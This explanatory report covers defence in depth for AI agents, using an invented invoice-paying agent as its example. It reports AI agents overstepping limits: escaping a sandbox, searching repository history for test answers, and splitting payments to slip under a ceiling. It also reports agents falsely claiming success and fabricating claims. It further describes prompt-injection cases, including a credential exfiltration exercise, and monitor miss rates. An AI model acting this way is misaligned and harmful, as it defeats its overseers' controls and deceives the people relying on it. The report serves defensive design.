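# Layered controls for AI agents against errors, adversarial inputs and infrastructure failure

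## What layered control means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent can mistakenly send an email, delete a file or make a payment before anyone checks it. Organisations that run agents therefore put controls around them: automated checks (rules, tests or other models that accept, block or flag an action without a person), human review, and isolation, which limits what the agent can reach. Because each of these misses some failures, layered control, or defence in depth, uses several different controls so that one can stop what another misses.

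The running example is an invented company whose agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and requests payment. It makes errors on 200 of them, and another 10 contain instructions written to mislead it. The company's reviewers can examine 500 cases a month carefully, and a separate payment service holds the bank credentials. Review alone is not enough, because reviewers who picked their 500 cases at random would see about ten of the 200 errors each month and one of the misleading invoices every two months.

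### One tool call, from input to effect

A language model only produces text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads the call and runs the tool.

The invoice agent starts when an email arrives with a document attached. The harness extracts the document's text and adds it to the model's context, the text the model works from, which also holds the company's standing instructions and the record of earlier steps. The model generates a request to the payment service with a supplier number, an amount and an order number. The harness parses the request and passes it on. The payment service uses its own credentials to instruct the bank, which transfers the money. The harness then adds the service's reply to the context, and the model goes on to its next step.

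A control can sit at any point in this chain. A filter can scan the document before the model reads it, and training and standing instructions can shape what the model tends to request. The most useful place for a control is between the request and the tool, because by then the model's output is a definite proposal and nothing has happened yet. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a database query, which the model may propose but a format validator and a policy engine should decide whether to run. The survey's general rule is that outside text may supply evidence or a draft plan but should never authorise an action by itself. New bank details on an invoice are therefore a claim for somebody to verify. Escalation, which means holding an action until a person has decided on it, also belongs between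 the request and the tool.

The tool can then apply its own limits. For example, the payment service can refuse any sum above a ceiling, whatever the harness sends. The tool's reply also needs checking, because it is new input and an outsider may have written part of it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes proxies that enforce rules on files and networks and can inspect what a tool returns before Claude reads it. Once an action has taken effect, the only remaining controls are logs and reversal, and a bank transfer is hard to reverse.

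### Errors, attacks and breakdowns

An ordinary error is a mistake nobody deliberately caused, such as a misread figure, a wrong command or an invented fact (a hallucination). Ordinary errors are more common under some conditions, such as when a scan is poor, but they do not change in response to checks. For example, misread totals do not become harder to spot when a company starts comparing totals with orders. A check that caught most of last month's errors should therefore catch about the same share next month, provided the invoices stay much the same.

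That inference does not hold for crafted inputs, which are text, files or web pages written to make an agent misbehave while looking acceptable to the checks. The most common kind is prompt injection, in which the agent treats the text of the input as instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute this weakness to natural language serving a model as data, instruction, policy and evidence all at once. Attackers look for what the checks miss, so a good record against past attacks is weak evidence about the next one.

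Security engineers knew about this asymmetry long before language models existed. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham described cryptographic protocols of only two to five messages in which people kept finding flaws years after publication, because a hostile opponent could alter the messages at will. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted "Murphy's computer", which has to survive random faults, with Satan's, where an intelligent adversary arranges the worst failure at the worst time. An adversary can also try again. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Whoever sent the ten crafted invoices will send more of the kind that gets paid, so those invoices matter more than their small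 number beside the 200 errors suggests.

Infrastructure failure is a breakdown in the systems that run and confine the agent, such as when a checking service crashes or a sandbox (an environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach) starts with the wrong settings. These breakdowns have various causes. *Schneider on Security* traces component failures to natural events such as storms, operators' errors to training and user interfaces, and design errors to a system's size and complexity relative to its developers' expertise. It also says it is too simple to assume that a system built to tolerate arbitrary faults will therefore withstand attack.

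Infrastructure failure differs from errors and attacks because it can disable the checks themselves. A crashed check affects every invoice until somebody restores it, while an error or attack affects only one. If the company's main check is down for one day in a thirty-day month and payments continue, about 330 invoices go through without it, and about seven of those are bad. The alternative is to fail closed, which means stopping an action when the control that should check it is unavailable.

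Overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what its user asked for or allowed, fits this division badly. Nobody induces it, so it originates as an ordinary error does, but the agent can try to get past the checks much as an attacker would. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search the history of a code repository for the answers to a test. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The claim that errors aren't directed at the checks is therefore more accurate for misread totals than for an agent that is trying hard to finish a task.

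### Where defence in depth comes from

The idea has roots in computer security and in the study of industrial accidents, and the two fields had different failures in mind.

On the security side, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for people who had to build systems without a complete method for preventing security flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that nobody had such a method for large general-purpose systems, and that penetration exercises on many such systems had all succeeded. Teachers still use the principles. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, gave the original pages to students of computer security more than forty years after they were published.

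*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. The invoice agent can ask for a payment but cannot log in to the bank.

*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly included access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Checks at start-up are still easy to forget. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let code run before the user had consented to anything.

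*Fail-safe defaults*, which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965, deny access unless there is a reason to grant it. The argument is that mistakenly denying access is easier to notice than mistakenly granting it. If the company keeps a list of approved suppliers and leaves a real one off, that supplier goes unpaid and soon complains. If it instead keeps a list of known fraudsters and leaves one off, it pays the fraudster, who has no reason to report the error.

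Another principle, separation of privilege, is the closest to layering. No single accident, deception or breach of trust can compromise a mechanism that requires two separately held keys. Kim et al. (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, argue that this whole tradition also applies to agents, because an agent combines a language model with conventional software and inherits that software's security problems.

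*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the picture most people now have of defence in depth to nuclear engineering, by way of John Wreathall, an engineer who worked with the psychologist James Reason. In 1987 the two sketched an accident model in which Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), the version that made the model famous, describes each defensive layer as a slice whose holes continually open, shut and move. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

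Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. If a manager doubles a reviewer's load and the reviewer approves a bad invoice at the end of a long day, the approval is an active failure and the doubled load is a latent condition. Reason's account of Chernobyl, where operators switched off one safety system after another, also shows that people can remove whole slices.

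Even specialists often understand only part of the Swiss cheese model. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people, mostly in health care quality, who claimed to know the model well. While 89% chose plugging a hole as a way to make a system safer, only 32% chose adding a slice, and 16.5% recognised that a procedure that softens the consequences of an error is also a slice. That last point matters a good deal for agents, since much of isolation serves to soften the consequences of errors.

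A more serious limit of the model here is that Perneger describes the holes as aligning by chance, whereas someone who writes a crafted invoice deliberately tries to get through them. Holes can also align because the layers share a weakness, as when two checks rely on the same language model. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It is why Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as layers of *independent* safeguards, and why, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the miss rates of several layers multiply only if the layers fail independently.

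### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

A deterministic control, such as the payment service's ceiling or the list of approved suppliers, enforces a fixed rule every time. A probabilistic control, usually a model, is right only some of the time. One example is a classifier that checks invoices for suspicious instructions. Its errors are measured by its miss rate, the share of bad cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate, the share of good cases it flags. Anthropic reports that the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code's "auto mode" misses about 17% of overreaching actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

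Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer deterministic controls wherever a security property can be expressed outside the model, since people can audit them and they do not depend on the model reasoning well under attack. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that one security test of a coding agent passed even though the relevant control was absent, because the model's behaviour varied from run to run. The study concludes that fixed rules belong in the harness, though it evaluated only four controls.

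*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) acknowledges that agents with fixed rules, or deterministic defences, complete fewer tasks than agents with probabilistic defences. It still rules out relying entirely on probabilistic defences in security-critical work, and it proposes measuring the benefit of fixed rules by how much an agent can do without calling on a person. That seems the fairer comparison for the invoice company, whose scarcest resource is the 500 cases its reviewers can handle.

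A fixed rule also misses errors, and it misses the same kinds every time because it covers only what somebody wrote down. For example, a rule that allows payments only to approved suppliers will block any payment to someone else, but it will never catch a wrong amount sent to the right supplier. An attacker who learns what the rule doesn't cover can reliably exploit the gap.

Human approval is only partly deterministic, although Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list it among the deterministic controls. The payment always waits until someone answers, but the answer depends on that person's judgment, which tends to get worse as requests pile up, a decline known as approval fatigue. Sensible designs use both kinds of control, with fixed rules to limit what the agent can do and fallible judges, human or machine, to reduce the harm still possible within those limits.

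### Likelihood times damage

Risk, in the usual definition, combines how probable a harm is with how severe it is. In its simplest form:

risk = likelihood of a failure × damage if it happens

Anthropic uses this split to explain why better models alone do not remove the risk. Training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, grows as companies hand over more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. If failures become half as frequent but twice as damaging, the risk is unchanged. Reason similarly divided the work into limiting dangerous errors and, since that will never wholly succeed, building systems that contain the damage.

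At the invoice company, automated checks and reviewers mainly make harm less likely, while the separate payment service limits how severe it can be. An agent that misreads an invoice, or follows instructions hidden in one, can still request a wrong payment, but whatever the cause, it cannot give away bank credentials that it never held.

Multiplying the two terms can give many small overpayments and a single emptied bank account the same expected cost over a year, but the company would survive only the overpayments. So the blast radius needs its own limit, however rare the checks have made failure.

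## Matching each threat to a control

Before a company can limit the damage an agent might do, it has to know what the agent can touch. Security engineers call this work threat modelling. For an agent it takes five steps:

1. List the agent's tools, data sources and credentials.
2. Write down what could go wrong with each.
3. Grade each action by how easily the company could undo it and how far its effects reach.
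4. Name a first control and a backup of a different kind.
5. Record what neither control covers.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends threat modelling when an organisation plans to deploy an agent. It also recommends classifying each of the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Public catalogues of known attacks help with this classification, but only the organisation knows what its agent is connected to, so the work starts with an inventory of those connections.

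### Listing what the agent can touch

The invoice agent has five tools, which let it read the mailbox where invoices arrive, look up orders, propose changes to supplier records, email suppliers with queries and request payments. Its data sources differ mainly in who can write to them. Anyone can send an invoice, but only staff can edit an order. Its credentials are logins for the mailbox and the order system and a token for submitting payment requests. The inventory should also note that the agent does not hold the bank credentials, so that somebody notices if this changes. It should list the checking service, the sandbox and the logs too, since any of them can fail.

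For each item, the company asks what would happen if the agent made a mistake with it, if an outsider controlled what came through it, or if the item stopped working. It should also ask how an agent that is determined to finish its task might use the item in a way nobody intended.

An inventory goes out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an imaginary procurement agent, much like the invoice agent, whose owners gave it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts and reviewed its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all that access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under the agent's own identity. The tool was low-risk by itself, but its real risk depended on the access of the agent that used it, so even minor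 tools need their own line in the inventory.

### Grading actions by reversibility and reach

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". Discarding a bad draft takes a few minutes, while a transfer to a fraudster can lose the whole sum. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. Reading has no side effects, drafts are fully reversible, and messages to customers are hard to reverse. The last class is creating further agents, which can multiply earlier errors.

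Reach is the second part of the grade. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) distinguishes effects that stay within the user's own files and records from those that extend to other people, outside addresses or shared systems. It also covers whether the action gives somebody standing access. One of the invoice agent's tools can change a supplier's bank details. Staff can correct a wrong change in seconds, so it looks harmless if the company considers only reversibility. But until somebody notices, every payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. The company should therefore grade a change of bank details above any single payment.

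A second person should review the grades a company gives its tools. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent tools into five reversibility classes, R0 to R4. When a co-author reviewed the draft grades of 148 tools, 75 stayed the same, 67 went up and six went down. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the figures don't show how often independent people would disagree. One reason for the differences was the assumption about who can carry out the recovery. A bank transfer is partly reversible if the bank's ability to recall it counts, but irreversible if only the company's own powers count. The company should write that assumption next to the grade.

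However, reversibility alone cannot determine which control an action needs. *AgentTrust* (2026) labels its test scenarios with a rubric that rates any irreversible action as at least high-risk and blocks high-risk actions. Applied literally at the invoice company, this rubric would block all 10,000 payments. Two more criteria from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* help: whether something independent of the model can verify the action, and whether an adversary can shape its inputs. A payment that matches an order written by staff is easy to verify independently, but a payment to an account that appears only on the invoice is hard to verify and easy for an adversary to manipulate.

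The agent itself should have no part in the grading. The six agencies recommend that designers or operators decide which actions need human approval.

### Choosing a first control and a backup

The backup should not share a weakness with the first control, so a language model pairs better with a payment ceiling than with a second language model. Chu (2026) formalizes this idea in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, showing that a control that reads only one layer of an agent's data cannot detect an attack that leaves no trace in that layer. The result follows almost directly from its definitions, so it has little bearing on real controls that read several layers. It does suggest checking, for each pair, whether the backup would detect anything unusual if the first control had failed.

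For the invoice agent, the five steps produce this table:

| Tool or system | What could go wrong | Undoing it, and reach | First control | Backup | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The agent misreads a total | Easy before payment; one invoice | Automated comparison with the order | Payment ceiling | Mistakes in the order itself, below the ceiling |
| Mailbox | The agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice | Depends on which tool it uses next | Payment service pays only approved suppliers, at the account on file | Reviewer examines flagged invoices | A crafted invoice from an approved supplier |
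| Supplier records | The agent proposes a fraudster's bank details | Easy to correct; every later payment to that supplier | Employee phones the supplier on the number already on file | Payment service delays the first payment to a new account | A fraudster who works for the supplier |
| Email to suppliers | The agent reveals another supplier's prices | Impossible; outside the company | Fixed templates, sent only to addresses on file | Agent can read only one supplier's records at a time | The right supplier's data sent to the wrong person there |
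| Payment request | The agent pays an invoice twice | Hard; outside the company | Automated search for duplicates | Staff compare payments with suppliers' monthly statements | Duplicates missing from the statement |
| Payment request | The agent splits a large invoice to stay under the ceiling | Hard; outside the company | Payment service adds up all requests for an order | Reviewer reads a weekly list of split payments | Splits across several orders |
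| Checking service | The service crashes | About 330 unchecked invoices a day | Payment service fails closed | Alert to staff on call | A service that keeps running but approves everything |

Testers can use the last column to decide where to look, and managers can use it to see what risk they are accepting. Chu similarly lists the controls needed for each of seven classes of attack and what still gets through. Chu recommends combining four controls against prompt injection from web pages, files and email, but warns that injected instructions can still stay in the agent's memory and take effect in a later session. If the invoice agent kept notes from one invoice to the next, the table would need another row for this threat.

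Each entry in the table is a claim that needs testing, preferably by switching on one control at a time. Maiorano (2026) did this in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* by running 17 attack probes against four simple simulated services. One had no defences, one had only a filter for suspicious phrases, one had only usage limits, and one had both, plus a login for its list of tools and a filter for leaked credentials. Only the service with all four controls stopped the probes that looked for tools open to anyone.

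The usage limits also appeared to prevent leaks of sensitive data, which was not their purpose. They cut off the series of requests before it reached the leak, so a team looking only at the result might have credited the wrong control. The phrase filter passed the original test, but when a language model reworded the attacks, its block rate fell by 15 percentage points for one class of attack and 25 for another. These were toy services that gave identical results on every run, so the percentages may not carry over to a real agent, though the method of testing each control by itself still applies.

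### One kind of control for each kind of failure?

One shortcut is to assign each kind of failure its own kind of control: automated checks for ordinary errors, human review for crafted inputs, and isolation for whatever remains. Ordinary errors do not adapt to the checks, but attackers adapt crafted inputs to them, so those inputs seem to call for human judgment. Isolation limits damage whatever the cause.

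The shortcut works for the misread total in the first row of the table, but it fails for the hidden instructions in the second. The company's reviewers can examine only 5% of the invoices, so an automated system has to choose which ones they see, and an attacker will try to keep a malicious invoice from being chosen. In practice, the payment service's fixed rule about suppliers and accounts gives more protection.

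Isolation does not fit its place in the shortcut either. It has to be in place before the agent starts, so it can't be added later to handle whatever the checks and reviewers have missed. It also doesn't prevent a wrong payment that the agent is entitled to request. The shortcut omits the last row because a crashed check is a failure of one of the controls.

A better rule is to start from the grade. If an action is hard to undo and has effects outside the company, the first control should be a fixed limit. A person can be the first control when there are few cases and the person has independent information, as with the phone call about new bank details. For everything else, the shortcut is still a reasonable first guess, provided the backup comes from a different category.

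### Anthropic's three risks and three places to defend

In a May 2026 account of how it contains its own agents, Anthropic divided the problem differently, into three risks. *User misuse* is when a user, through malice or carelessness, directs the agent to do something harmful. *Model misbehaviour* is when the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. *External attackers* work through tools, files or networks, and may use prompt injection or attack the software around the agent.

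Anthropic then names three places to defend. Controls on the *environment*, such as sandboxes and limits on network access, determine what the agent can reach. Controls on the *model*, such as training, standing instructions and classifiers, shape what it tends to do. The third place is the *external content* that tools, plugins and searches bring in. A company can vet these tools and restrict their permissions, but a vetted tool can still deliver a poisoned document.

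Checking the invoice table against the nine combinations of risk and place shows that it has no row for an employee who tells the agent to pay a friend's company. The table does cover a check that crashes without anyone attacking it, which Anthropic's three risks do not. Anthropic's scheme also groups a misread total with a sandbox escape under model misbehaviour, although a comparison with the order catches only the misread total.

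Some cases don't fit neatly into any such scheme. Careless and dishonest employees both fall under user misuse, but a clear warning may stop the careless ones and will not stop the dishonest ones. An agent that splits an invoice to stay under the payment limit is misbehaving, even though it is trying to finish the job its user gave it.

An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 involved all three risks. A researcher posing as a colleague persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was external, the instructions came from a legitimate user, and the model carried them out. Anthropic's defences at the model layer rely on the user's intentions, and here the user had typed the request. Anthropic concludes that only environmental limits on which files the agent could read and where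 it could send data could have stopped the attack.

The environment can fail as well. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file could make the company's Cowork product send a user's files to an attacker's account through an approved web domain. The sandbox enforced its rule correctly, but the rule allowed more than its designers realised.

These cases are a reason to arrange the table by tool instead of by cause. The company may never find out whether a request to change bank details came from a misreading, a crafted invoice or a deceived employee, but phoning the supplier is the right response to all three.

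### What published defences cover

A company will find far more research on controls for some threats than for others. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers, 92 of which proposed or evaluated a defence. In 72 of those 92, the main defence acts before outside content can influence the agent's reasoning, for example by filtering the input. Only 20 place it later, between the request and the tool, where it can examine tool calls and their results.

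Attention is uneven across attacks too. Shahriar and colleagues could assign a main attack class to 81 defence papers:

| Main attack class | Defence papers |
|---|---|
| Injection | 30 |
| Manipulation of the agent, including misuse of its tools | 18 |
| Poisoning of data or memory, and extraction of information | 15 |
| Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training | 9 |
| Automated red-teaming | 5 |
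| Tampering before the agent runs, such as a poisoned plugin | 3 |
| Instructions that spread from agent to agent | 1 |

These counts measure researchers' interest, so thirty papers on injection do not show that the problem is solved. A smaller review, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found 17 studies of defences, of which twelve dealt with detection and five solely with reducing the harm.

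Chu's survey sorts 116 papers by when an attack takes effect as well as by seven layers of an agent, from the model to its memory, its tools and the rules that govern it. An attack can work at once, later in the same session, in a later session, or at no predictable time, as with a dormant backdoor or a slow drift in behaviour. Of the 28 combinations of layer and timing, seven have no published defence. Three of the seven concern the model itself and two concern the supply chain of tools and packages. The other two concern the use of tools and coordination between agents. In six of the seven, the harm comes in a later session or at no predictable time.

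Chu counts documented attacks in three of the seven undefended combinations. The number is probably at least four, because the survey also places six papers, including work on backdoors in models, in another of them. One person did all the sorting, and Chu considers each count accurate to within one at best. The survey records what papers claim to defend against, so a combination listed as defended may still lack a defence that works. None of the ten security benchmarks Chu examined tests attacks that span sessions or lie dormant, so claims to defend against those attacks are hard to check.

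If the invoice company's agent keeps no memory between invoices, one invoice cannot plant instructions that affect the next. The company would still depend on its model and tool suppliers for protection against a dormant backdoor.

Information leaks are another weak spot. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares controls outside the model and finds that most block forbidden actions well but do poorly at keeping data confidential. It is therefore easier to stop the invoice agent from making a forbidden payment than from leaking its suppliers' prices.

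Ordinary errors barely appear in the counts of attacks and defences. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) include them by separating threats caused by an agent's own flaws from those caused by outside attackers or by interaction. They find that defences centred on the model are well established, while work on risks among several agents is still exploratory. Even so, a company reading the security literature will learn much more about its ten crafted invoices than about its 200 errors.

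### Who is responsible for each control

The invoice company did not train the model and cannot fix its weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility among five groups in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (3 June 2026). Developers, whom the brief describes chiefly as those responsible for the underlying model, should anticipate how others will deploy it, assess the general risks and keep improving its resistance to prompt injection. Deployers should sandbox the agent, restrict its access, validate inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs. The other groups are providers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as merchants whose sites agents visit, and users, who decide how much access to grant.

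The government guidance assigns design duties mainly to developers, development duties to developers and vendors, and deployment and operation duties to vendors and operators. Under the guidance, developers, who build the agent, should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, build in points where a person can approve or interrupt its work, log its actions by default and provide a way to return to an earlier version. Operators should extend the agent's access in phases, prevent it from writing to its own logs, settle who is legally accountable and rehearse their response to an incident.

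A company that buys a model and writes its own harness is mostly a deployer in the brief's terms, but it is both developer and operator under the government guidance. It would miss several of its duties if it read only the list for deployers.

The two documents also differ in scope. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on attacks and adds that the same layers may help against accidental harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors directly address hallucinations, misunderstood instructions and failures that spread from one component to another, and they recommend systems that stop and escalate when uncertain. Their document is more useful for the 200 errors and the crashed check.

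The Forum and the agencies both want a person to approve the most consequential actions. The Forum warns that people who ignore approval requests or click through them may create an "illusion of oversight". The agencies would require prior approval for every high-impact action, but let each organisation decide which actions are high-impact. If the invoice company counted every payment as high-impact, it would need 10,000 approvals a month, twenty times what its reviewers can examine carefully.

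The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices doesn't obviously qualify. The company could argue that the ceiling and the fixed list of accounts make each request low-risk, but that argument depends on the payment service enforcing both limits every time.

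## Automated checks for ordinary errors

An ordinary error, such as a misread total, can stay within the payment service's fixed limits, so catching it requires checking the content of the request. These checks range from fixed rules that run almost instantly to language models that read the whole case. The company should run the fast, exact checks first to leave less work for the slower, less reliable ones.

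### Format, type and arithmetic

Format and type rules check the form of a value. In a payment request, the supplier number must have the right number of digits, the amount must be a positive number with two decimal places, and no field may be empty. An international bank account number includes two check digits, which let a program detect almost any single mistyped character. These rules catch malformed requests and calls to tools that do not exist. They take almost no computing time, but the company has to update them when it adds a currency or changes its numbering.

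Format checks cannot catch a wrong value in the right form. If the agent reads 1,840.00 as 1,340.00, its request is still well formed. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) centers its test of error detection in agents on mistakes that get past format checks, because agent software often stops the more obvious ones already.

Arithmetic catches many of these mistakes, since the figures on an invoice depend on one another. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) lists several checks: line items should add up to the subtotal, tax and total should reconcile, and the invoice date should come before the due date. If the lines and tax add up to 1,840.00, a total of 1,340.00 fails. The invoice can also be checked against the order, which provides a figure that the supplier did not write. The harness, rather than the agent, should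 fetch that figure from the order system, because the agent can misquote an order as easily as an invoice.

Arithmetic tests miss errors that leave the sums consistent. If the agent mistakes euros for dollars, the figures on the invoice still agree, and an invoice on which the supplier overcharges can also add up. The main drawback of these tests is false alarms. Suppliers round tax differently, add freight or deliver part of an order, so the company has to allow some tolerance, and any error smaller than the tolerance gets through.

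### Matching each fact to its source

A hallucinated value may fit the surrounding data, but it usually does not appear in the source document. Răduță and colleagues, of the software vendor FlowX.AI, describe a check that searches the source text for each extracted value. An exact match scores highest. If there is none, the program looks for a near match, which allows for formatting differences such as "1,840.00" and "1 840,00". It also looks for the value beside an expected label, such as "Amount Due", to catch errors such as a subtotal reported as the total. The check does not use a language model, so fluent wording cannot influence the result.

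Matching the agent's output against the source text does not catch errors in that text. If the program that converts a scan into text turns an 8 into a 3, the agent copies the wrong figure and the check finds a perfect match. Răduță and colleagues therefore also grade the quality of each scanned page and send pages that score below 85% to a stronger model. Their performance figures are illustrative, so they do not show how many errors the method catches in practice. Matching amounts and dates takes little effort, but a sentence that summarises or infers something has no exact counterpart in the source, so a person or another model has to check it.

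An agent's claims need checking even when it states them confidently. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Claude Fable 5 reported accurate figures from result files and, in the same tone, made three fabricated claims about the study behind them. The user found the fabrications by questioning inconsistencies.

Agents now differ widely by model in how often they invent facts. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives agents 120 legal tasks and checks each finished document against the task's source files. In results that run to November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at its medium setting averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting averaged 0.75, and Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 1.68. Yet Muse Spark also met 96% of the grading criteria, the highest share among the fifteen leading entries. Checking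 a document for required content is evidently a poor way to detect invented facts, so they need a separate check.

Published hallucination rates also depend heavily on the definition. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). It answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 of the remaining 21 points). LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most of the questions it cannot answer correctly. The invoice company would do better to count wrong values as a share of all invoices, and to keep a separate count of the invoices that the agent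 hands to a person because it is unsure.

### Running code against tests

Unlike the invoice agent, many agents write code, which a program can check by running it on known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. This quickly exposes a common kind of hallucination, the confident fabrication. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models and found that 66% of their code hallucinations were of this kind, some complete with a version number or a quotation from a manual. Even the model with the lowest rate invented methods in standard libraries. A human reader might believe such a method exists, but code that calls it fails when run.

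Tests can catch faults only in the behaviour they exercise. They also require computing time, a safe place to run the code and, above all, the work of writing them. Agents increasingly do that work themselves, with mixed results. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten agents through 89 command-line tasks. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, recorded the result of the agent's own checks, and separately ran the official grader on that solution.

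The agents almost always checked their work. On average they detected 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of correct ones, but only 52% of the solutions they passed were correct, because only 32% of first solutions were correct. Out of every 100 solutions, the checks passed about 29 of the 32 correct ones and 26 of the 68 wrong ones. At the invoice company, where 98% of the work is good, a pass from a check with the same rates would be right 99% of the time, but the check would also raise about 950 false alarms a month.

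Stronger agents did not catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 caught 50% and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%, probably because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to detect. Agents also repaired only 49% of the errors they detected. An agent's correction therefore needs to go through the same checks as the original.

Automated checks need testing on good cases as well as bad ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that judge whether a solution is valid. In all 36 configurations, these programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything, and such programs would score perfectly if tested only on invalid solutions.

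### Asking the same question again

Language models can give different answers to the same question, and an answer that changes from run to run is suspect. The company can have the agent read an invoice three times and flag it if the totals differ. Qiu and colleagues class this as a method that needs no outside evidence, so it is useful when there is no order or source text to compare the answer with.

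It catches unstable errors only. Suppose the model makes a particular misreading in a share *q* of its runs and otherwise reads the invoice correctly. If the runs are independent, the chance that *k* of them disagree is:

1 − *q*<sup>k</sup> − (1 − *q*)<sup>k</sup>

If a misreading occurs 30% of the time, the chance that three runs disagree is 63%. If it occurs 95% of the time, the chance falls to 14%, and if the model misreads the scan the same way every time, the runs never disagree. Three readings also cost three times as much as one, so the method is better used on doubtful invoices than on all 10,000.

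### A second model as judge

Some errors are visible only to a reader who understands the documents. An invoice for "consulting, March" may match the amount on an order for office chairs, and no arithmetic check or text search will reveal the mismatch. A second language model can compare the two descriptions and assess summaries and explanations that have no exact counterpart in the source.

Where a fixed check is possible, it is usually better than a model's judgment. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 completed computer tasks that people had also graded. A program that read the application's exact state agreed with the people on 113 tasks, while a model that judged from the record of the agent's steps agreed on 95. The model often had to infer the result from a partial view of the screen.

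Judging a long series of agent steps is harder still. Qiu and colleagues took records of real agents at work, planted errors in some of them, and asked 14 models which records contained one. The test was balanced, so guessing would score 50%. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, where most models did little better than guessing. The models almost never answered that they were uncertain, although the test allowed it. Newer models have since overtaken the best ones tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and may well do better on this test.

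A judge model can also believe an agent that confidently reports finishing a task it did not finish. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed success when the database showed otherwise, for instance by announcing a refund that never happened. These false successes made up 616 of 1,730 failures. Advani scored detectors by how often they ranked a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of five judge models scored 0.64, and giving judges the full task specification did not help. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks and took about a millisecond per case, compared with four seconds for a judge.

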